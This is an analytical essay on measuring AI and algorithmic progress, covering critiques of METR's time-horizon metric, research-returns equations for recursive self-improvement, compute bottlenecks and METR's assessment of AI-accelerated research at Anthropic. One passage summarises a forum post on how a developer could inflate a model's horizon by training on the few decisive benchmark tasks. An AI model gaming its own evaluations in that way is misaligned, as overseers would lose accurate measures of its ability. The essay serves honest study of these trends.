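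A count of theoretical breakthroughs would give a result that barely saves any time the same weight as a discovery that makes a program 50,000 times faster. One such result concerns the all-pairs shortest paths problem, which is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. The standard method takes about n³ steps for n points. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, reduced the exponent from 3 to 2.9995, building on a proof by an Anthropic model. Many computer scientists had believed that the exponent could not be lowered even this much, so the result is a major one for theory. But even if each step takes no longer than before, the new method saves less than 1 percent of the time on a million points. It would halve the time only if the number of points had 603 digits.

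The result also affects a common explanation for the lack of progress. Li and colleagues cite earlier work which found that about half of the problems studied already have optimal algorithms, meaning that no method can have a lower growth rate. Some proofs of optimality need no assumptions. For example, any method that sorts by comparing items needs about n log₂ n comparisons, and a program that has to read all n items needs at least n steps.

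Other proofs show only that an algorithm is optimal if some unproved hypothesis is true, and in 2026 four of the main hypotheses turned out to be false:

- The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis supported claims that n³ was the best possible for several other network problems, such as finding the most central point. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted it.
- The 3SUM hypothesis says that checking whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero takes about n² steps. It supported similar claims in geometry, such as for checking whether any three of n points lie on one line. The same paper refuted it.
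- The Exponential Time Hypothesis says that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. Its stronger version supported the claim that about n² steps is the best possible for edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one text into another. OpenAI refuted both versions, and so did Anthropic in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

Refuting the hypothesis removes the reason for thinking that edit distance can't be calculated faster, but it doesn't by itself provide a faster method. Surveys that counted such problems as finished now need to count them as open. The results about sorting and reading the input still stand.

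### METR's tasks, testers and threshold

METR's time horizon has attracted more accusations of selection than any other AI trend. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human completion times come from too few people. Marcus objects to the 50 percent success rate and the focus on software. Each of these flaws, if real, could change the horizon's level, its growth rate or both, but only a change in the growth rate would affect the comparison with Moore's law.

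Witkin's strongest evidence on realism comes from METR's original study, in which Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a single mistake can ruin the work or whether conditions change while it is under way. No model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result, and it would have given readers a better idea of how useful the models were at the time. But Kwa and colleagues also found that models improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves, so the objection is more a reason to lower estimates of the models' ability than to lower estimates of how fast they were improving.

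Some models may have been trained on the answers. Witkin notes that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of the original 170 tasks, have public solutions. This could affect the measured growth as well as the level, because newer models have usually been trained on more recent text, which is more likely to include a solution posted a few years ago.

The human times came from a small group that METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin counts 286 successful attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour, which gave people a reason to work slowly, although it also offered bonuses for finishing quickly. These are good reasons to distrust any single time horizon, but they matter much less for the doubling time, which hardly changed when ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the timings.

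A more worrying kind of selection happens when researchers write the tasks. According to METR's note on the method's limits, benchmark developers mostly create tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. If they guess correctly, models will master those tasks within that time, regardless of their progress on tasks that nobody expected AI to manage. METR also had no strict rule for choosing the tasks it added to Time Horizon 1.1, which made the trend since 2023 steeper.

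The forum post *How to game the METR plot* describes how an AI developer could exploit a small set of tasks. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models of the time, so solving one or two more would noticeably raise a model's horizon. Many of these tasks involve cybersecurity or machine learning, so a company could train on practice problems in those fields.

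Marcus's objection to the 50 percent threshold is partly about level. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 4 hours at 80 percent success, compared with 16 hours at 50 percent. METR's usual answer is that the horizon has grown at a similar pace at both rates. But its method makes this likely. Under METR's formula,

80 percent horizon = 50 percent horizon × (1/4)^(1/β),

where β is the steepness of the curve. If β stays at 1, the 80 percent horizon is always a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, so the two must double at the same pace. METR acknowledges that they aren't fully independent, because it fits one simple curve to all the results. The similar growth is therefore weak evidence that reliability is keeping up, and OpenAI's records of real research suggest that it isn't.

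Marcus also points out that METR has no results for success rates of 95 or 99 percent. It is therefore not yet known how fast AI is improving at the 99 percent level. METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, more than the 228 in all of Time Horizon 1.1. Fewer than 1 in 100 of those tasks could contain errors, because a larger share of broken tasks would keep even a perfect model below 99 percent.

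### Do other fields show the same growth?

METR tested the objection about software by applying its method to other kinds of work. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, doubling every two to six months in each. The fast growth was therefore not limited to METR's own tasks.

The level varied much more. For tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen, as a person does, the horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models were bad at interpreting images. That is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if both horizons doubled every seven months, computer use would trail software by three to four years. Physical work was further behind in some cases. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes,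 compared with two hours for software tasks.

METR's comparison is the best answer so far to the charge that METR picked a favourable field, but it has the same weakness as Grace's six fields. Researchers can calculate a horizon only for fields that have a test, and most tests have answers that a computer can check. Developers can also use such answers to train models by reinforcement learning. Growth could therefore be similar across all the fields METR measured and still be much slower in fields where people disagree about what a good answer is.

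Models did poorly on the tasks of that kind that METR added in November 2026, which were designing tests and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. These findings show that models' judgement lags behind their programming, but results from a single date don't establish a trend. Repeating the same tasks with later models would show whether the gap is closing.

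Results also vary within a single job. OpenAI reports that its coding agents succeeded on their own at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent that involved launching one, and 25 percent that involved writing the code that serves a model to users. Someone could make the agents look impressive or disappointing by reporting only one of these kinds of task.

A company's records of its own work are a better sample than a benchmark, because employees chose the tasks for their usefulness rather than for how easily a computer could score them. At Google, Naam found that the tasks AI could handle with 80 percent success took people about 9 minutes. Benchmark scores would predict tasks 41 times as long, a larger gap than the factor of 33 at OpenAI. Naam notes that part of the gap was expected, because METR times skilled people who are new to a task and thought that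 an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even after a full tenfold adjustment, a gap of three to four times remains.

The criticism that the indicators were chosen to flatter is therefore correct for most claims about AI's level of ability, such as "AI can now do a day's work". It is less convincing for the doubling time, which has held up across several fields where computers can check the answers. Nobody has enough data to calculate a doubling time for work that depends on judgement.

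### Was Moore's law itself a lucky pick?

People could also accuse Moore's law of being a flattering choice, because it describes a technology they remember, out of thousands, for improving quickly for half a century. *Technological Improvement Rate Predictions for All Technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2021) sorts 97 percent of US patents into 1,757 technologies and estimates how fast each was improving, which helps show how unusual that record was. Few technologies have good performance records, so the estimates rely on an earlier finding that technologies improve faster when their patents are more central in the network of citations between patents.

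The estimates run from 1.9 percent a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 229 percent, for software that manages computer networks. About four-fifths of the technologies improve by less than 25 percent a year, and so take roughly three years or more to double. Moore's law, at 41 percent a year, is in the fast minority, so a technology can improve much more slowly than that and still outpace most others.

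The fastest-improving technologies in the study are mostly software. This supports the view that software can improve as fast as hardware or faster, but the rates are predicted from patents, not measured from performance. Many algorithms also have no patent, and companies may patent software for reasons largely unrelated to its quality.

Moore's law was therefore a selected example and a poor guide to how a typical technology behaves, but its record is still real. Someone who picks the fastest of many trends should expect it to slow down, because part of its past speed was probably luck. But Moore published the two-year doubling in 1975, and transistor counts kept close to it for almost four decades. People tend to forget the forecasts from the 1970s that failed, so even this success is partly selected. Still, a trend that continues for decades after someone names it is much better evidence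 than one found by searching old data.

### Checks for selection

1. Ask how the indicator got onto the chart. If fast growth was a condition, look for a list that someone drew up without knowing the results, such as the problems in a set of textbooks or all the work a company did in a month.
2. Report the whole range, including the share of cases that barely improved. For algorithms that share is nearly half.
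3. Recalculate the trend for the problem sizes that users have. If the doubling time changes, give the size every time you quote it.
4. Try every reasonable start date and publish all the results.
5. Fit one trend to the record-holders and another to all the systems, and say which one answers the question.
6. Find out who wrote the test, whether they expected AI to pass it soon, and whether developers could have trained on it.
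7. Decide whether an objection affects the level or the growth rate. A sample of slow workers changes the first, while tasks that suit each new model better than the last change the second.
8. Write down the indicator, the tasks and the success rate now, and test the trend only on systems that come out later.

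## Judging whether the gains compound

People who say that progress in AI compounds can mean three different things:

- A quantity grows by a constant percentage, as money does in a savings account.
- Separate gains multiply. If a new training method needs a third of the compute and the developer also buys four times as much, the result is the same as using 12 times as much compute with the old method. (In practice, improvements to one network often overlap and give less than their product.)
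- Each gain speeds up the next one. A company might use its newest model to write and test the software for training the following model, and so finish that model sooner.

Under Moore's law, transistor counts grew by a roughly constant percentage each year as separate improvements multiplied together, but better chips never sped up chip research enough to offset its growing difficulty. A software trend can therefore match Moore's law without better software making progress accelerate. Claiming such acceleration is a much bigger claim, and a straight line on a logarithmic axis is not evidence for it.

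### Exponential growth without an explosion

In a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten pointed out that a savings account that pays 1 percent interest grows exponentially, but it doubles only about every 70 years and never makes its owner unimaginably rich. Even a high growth rate may change less than one expects. Felten put the growth of computing power at 60 percent a year, or about ten-billion-fold in total, and argued that this had not fundamentally changed human life. People value computing power for what they can do with it, and each further doubling tends to help them less.

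Felten's post replied to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Felten's counterexample is chess, where computers' ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, so that the speed of improvement grows only as the logarithm of a machine's intelligence, then intelligence after time T grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

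The chess example depends on the choice of scale, since the same progress looks exponential when plotted as odds of winning instead of ratings. Neither curve shows how much faster a better machine would do research. Research speed avoids the problem of scale because it has a natural unit, the time a given improvement takes. Felten also treats faster-than-exponential growth as impossible because no growth rate can become infinite, but the rate could rise for years and then level off.

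### The research equation

Economists who study this kind of feedback describe research with a short equation. Let A be efficiency, meaning how much a unit of compute accomplishes, and let R be the amount of research effort at a given moment. In the form that Tadepalli uses,

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β).

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how strongly growth responds to effort. When λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth. When it is lower, growth less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. When β is 0, they don't get harder to find, and when it is 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth that the same effort produces.

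As long as people do the research, R depends on hiring. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips.

1. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R is proportional to A.
2. Putting A in place of R makes the growth rate proportional to A^λ × A^(−β), or A^(λ − β).
3. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows down.

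Progress therefore speeds itself up when r = λ/β is greater than 1. The ratio r is the returns to research, the number of doublings of efficiency that one doubling of cumulative research effort buys. Researchers can estimate it from history because, when efficiency grows at a steady rate,

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort.

How much r matters is easiest to see with λ = 1, which makes β equal to 1/r. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI workforce has also doubled, so it takes

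2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. At r = 1.07, the next doubling needs 1.91 times as much research from a workforce twice as large, and takes about 4 percent less time. At r = 0.83, it needs 2.31 times as much research and takes 15 percent more time.

### Do harder problems prevent acceleration?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that growth like this is very unlikely to last. He first points out how much supporters of the hypothesis assume. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Similar curves have misled people before. In a well-known 1960 model, which fitted such a curve to world population growth, the population became infinite by 2026. It is now expected to level off at around 11 billion.

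Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish go first. US regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in whoever works on it. Even a small decline in research productivity would compound into a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

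The research equation already includes this decline, as β, and still allows acceleration. Each doubling can take more work than the last but less time, if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. Under Moore's law, one of Thorstad's own examples, transistor counts doubled about five times for every doubling of research effort, so r was around 5. If chips had done the research, in proportion to their transistors, the research workforce would have doubled each time the work needed for a doubling grew by 14 percent. But chips could do only a little of the research, so progress didn't accelerate in this way.

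Thorstad's argument is stronger when he says that high returns may not continue. The equation treats β as constant, but some improvements can be made only once. Tadepalli gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a network's size and the amount of data it is trained on. The philosopher David Chalmers inferred from the gap between Alan Turing and an average person that small gains in ability lead to large gains in the machines people design. Thorstad rejects this argument for the same reason, since one example from the first years of computing can't show what happens after the easy discoveries are gone.

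Thorstad also claimed that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains in performance, citing chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasts and the modelling of oil reservoirs. He invited defenders of the intelligence explosion to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, published the following year, is one, although it measures the length of tasks rather than intelligence.

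### Estimates of the returns to research

Tadepalli compares a new estimate of r with earlier ones. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it for computer chess in 2024, and Ho and Parker Whitfill did so for image recognition and language models in 2025. The table's last two columns apply the formula for λ = 1, and the final one assumes that the first doubling takes a year. At a constant pace, ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) would take ten years.

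| Basis of the estimate | r | Range | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 15% longer | 20.6 years |
| AI efficiency, several sources (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 4% shorter | 8.2 years |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 13% shorter | 5.7 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 28% shorter | 3.5 years |

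Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1. The other ranges include values on both sides of 1, so they don't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down. When r is just above 1, progress accelerates slowly at first. At 1.07, the fourth doubling takes 87 percent as long as the first. In the equation, any r above 1 produces infinite efficiency in a finite time (3.6 years at 1.89, 23 years at 1.07). No real system can do that, so r would have to fall below 1 at some point. The estimates describe the start of the process and give little information about how far it would go.

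Tadepalli gets the figure of 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of AI systems' efficiency by the growth rate of staff numbers at leading AI companies. Efficiency doubled about every 9.0 months, and staff numbers doubled about every 9.7 months. However, Tadepalli's main evidence on efficiency runs from April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures start in late 2022.

The efficiency rate also combines four estimates that disagree. Dividing each one by the same growth in staff gives very different answers:

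| Estimate of efficiency growth | r |
|---|---|
| Falling price of running models, after removing cheaper hardware | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train image networks | 1.07 |
| Gains in language models that don't depend on scale | 0.10 |

### Capability as well as efficiency

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI already does all of the research. Tadepalli drops that assumption and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research each unit of compute produces on those tasks. Acceleration can then sustain itself only if both improve fast enough.

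If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but overall progress is still limited by the people doing the rest. If AI becomes more capable without becoming more efficient, it can take on more tasks, but the same chips have to run them all, so each task gets less compute. Efficiency gains are like an increase in the number of AI researchers. Without them, the research workforce stays the same size while the problems get harder.

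Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none longer. Given the distribution of METR's task lengths, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that people still have to do. Tadepalli counts only the 46 percent of the horizon's growth that comes from better software, because the question is what would happen on fixed hardware. This gives returns for capability of 3.45, well above the required 1, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

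That comfortable margin depends on using METR's fastest-growing measure, the horizon at 50 percent success since 2023. With the rough doubling time of 19 months implied by OpenAI's research records at 80 percent success, the returns for capability would fall to about 0.8. If a research task counts as automated only when AI does it reliably, capability could be the obstacle.

To allow for the uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with a random value for every input. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49 percent of them. Only capability did in 37 percent, only efficiency did in 7 percent, and neither did in the remaining 7 percent.

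The 49 percent figure is the share of input combinations that pass when the inputs come from ranges chosen to cover the published estimates. As Tadepalli says, it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The ranges don't reflect how likely each value is. The result is close to half mainly because the central estimate of r for efficiency is close to 1. Doubling the width of that range would reflect much greater ignorance, but slightly more than half of the r values for efficiency would still be above 1. The share also depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth passed, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

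In the simulations, Tadepalli also leaves out the compute that experiments need, and including it would make acceleration harder. The model gives no special role to AI that chooses research directions better than the best people do, and adding one could make acceleration easier.

### Experiments need compute

AI researchers test most ideas by training networks, and a larger workforce would still need chips to do so. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training of its products.

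A simple case shows how much this could matter. Suppose that research effort depends on both labour and experimental compute:

R = labour^s × experimental compute^(1 − s),

where s is labour's share of research spending. If AI supplies the labour and the stock of chips is fixed, then R grows only as A^s. The condition for acceleration becomes r > 1/s. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues report puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. With s equal to a third, r would have to exceed 3, which only the very top of the range for language models does.

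Counting compute as a research input also lowers the estimates of r. If two-thirds of research effort is compute that triples every year, total effort has grown faster than the number of staff, and Tadepalli's estimate falls from 1.07 to 0.90.

The best reply is that better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a network of a given quality takes half as much compute to train, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. If all experiments benefited fully, both inputs would grow with A and the condition would again be r > 1. This requires researchers to learn what they need from networks that stay small or take less compute to train over time. The reply fails if they need ever larger experiments to find out what works in the largest models.

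The answer also depends on how easily labour can replace compute. With plenty of AI researchers, a company could plan experiments more carefully and run fewer. If that works well, fixed hardware limits progress only mildly, but if every idea needs its own large test, extra researchers soon add nothing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily one replaces the other in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative price of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and Tadepalli says the estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution.

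### Gains that stop when compute stops

Some better methods pay off only as networks get larger, which raises a second doubt about progress on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues compare two formulas for capability C, where A is now the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The usual one is

C = A × T.

Their extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) means the smaller of the two. Start with A and T both at 100, so that C is 10,000 either way. If AI researchers then improve the algorithms tenfold, the usual formula gives 100,000. The alternative still gives 10,000, because the developer lacks the compute to make use of the better algorithms. However fast research goes, capability stays where it is until someone builds more chips.

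Real methods lie between these formulas. The r of 0.10 in the table above counts only the improvements that work equally well at every scale, according to the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. It may be the most relevant figure for fixed hardware, although it rests on experiments with small networks. Cunningham and colleagues say the evidence is conclusive that past gains favoured large scales, which seems too strong for experiments of that size.

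They also offer a good reason why the pattern might not persist. Developers have had growing budgets for years, so they looked for methods that work well in large networks. A company that could get no more chips would have reason to seek methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Past progress, made while compute was growing, may therefore understate what researchers could achieve without that growth.

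### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues turn the condition for acceleration into a test that a company could apply to its own models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

1. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so r is 1.
2. Doubling efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points.
3. For the next doubling to come just as quickly, those 4.5 points have to double the company's research output. That works out to roughly 15 percent for each point.

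The ECI's arbitrary unit doesn't matter here. If points were half the size, a doubling of efficiency would add twice as many points, and each point would have to contribute about half as much.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Even if that estimate is accurate, productivity rose by about 9 percent per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold increase over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger, and that their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

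The result is rough because the productivity figure comes from a survey, so r could easily be above or below 1. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a direct test of how far AI can get on a problem by itself. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small public language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent of speed-up, but their returns fell much more slowly than the agents' did. On this task, at least, better and cheaper agents would mostly have reached the same plateau sooner.

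AI may also speed up only part of the work, which gives a burst of growth instead of a lasting acceleration. Suppose training a model has two stages that each take 50 units of compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, just under a twofold gain, and further progress on that stage can save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result. Progress could therefore speed up in programming and mathematics while staying much slower elsewhere.

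### Anthropic's models in 2026

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the estimate very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

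The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

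METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the rise, Anthropic's pace would have reached about 1.2 without AI. Most of the help came from AI assisting human researchers rather than working alone.

There is now good reason to think that gains in AI are speeding up later gains, but this doesn't establish that the effect is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. The condition r > 1 applies to progress with fixed hardware and staff, while Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout. Over one year, a single jump from one steady pace to another would also look the same as the start of a continuing acceleration. Infobae reports METR's own cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may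 have been unusually slow. If it was, a return to normal would look like a speed-up. METR also thinks its figure could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, where they estimated that the best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers do. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the total speed-up would be only 1.8 times. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation of 9 percent relies on the same kind of self-report.

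Outsiders can check very little of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap and so increase the risks that worry METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed about some points.

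The redactions matter most for judging what might stop the acceleration. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind several times during the assessment. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't compare it with the published arguments about experiments and scale.

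Cunningham and colleagues list the figures companies could share that would help outsiders most: how fast their algorithms' efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. The first two would give a much better estimate of r than staff numbers and public test scores can.
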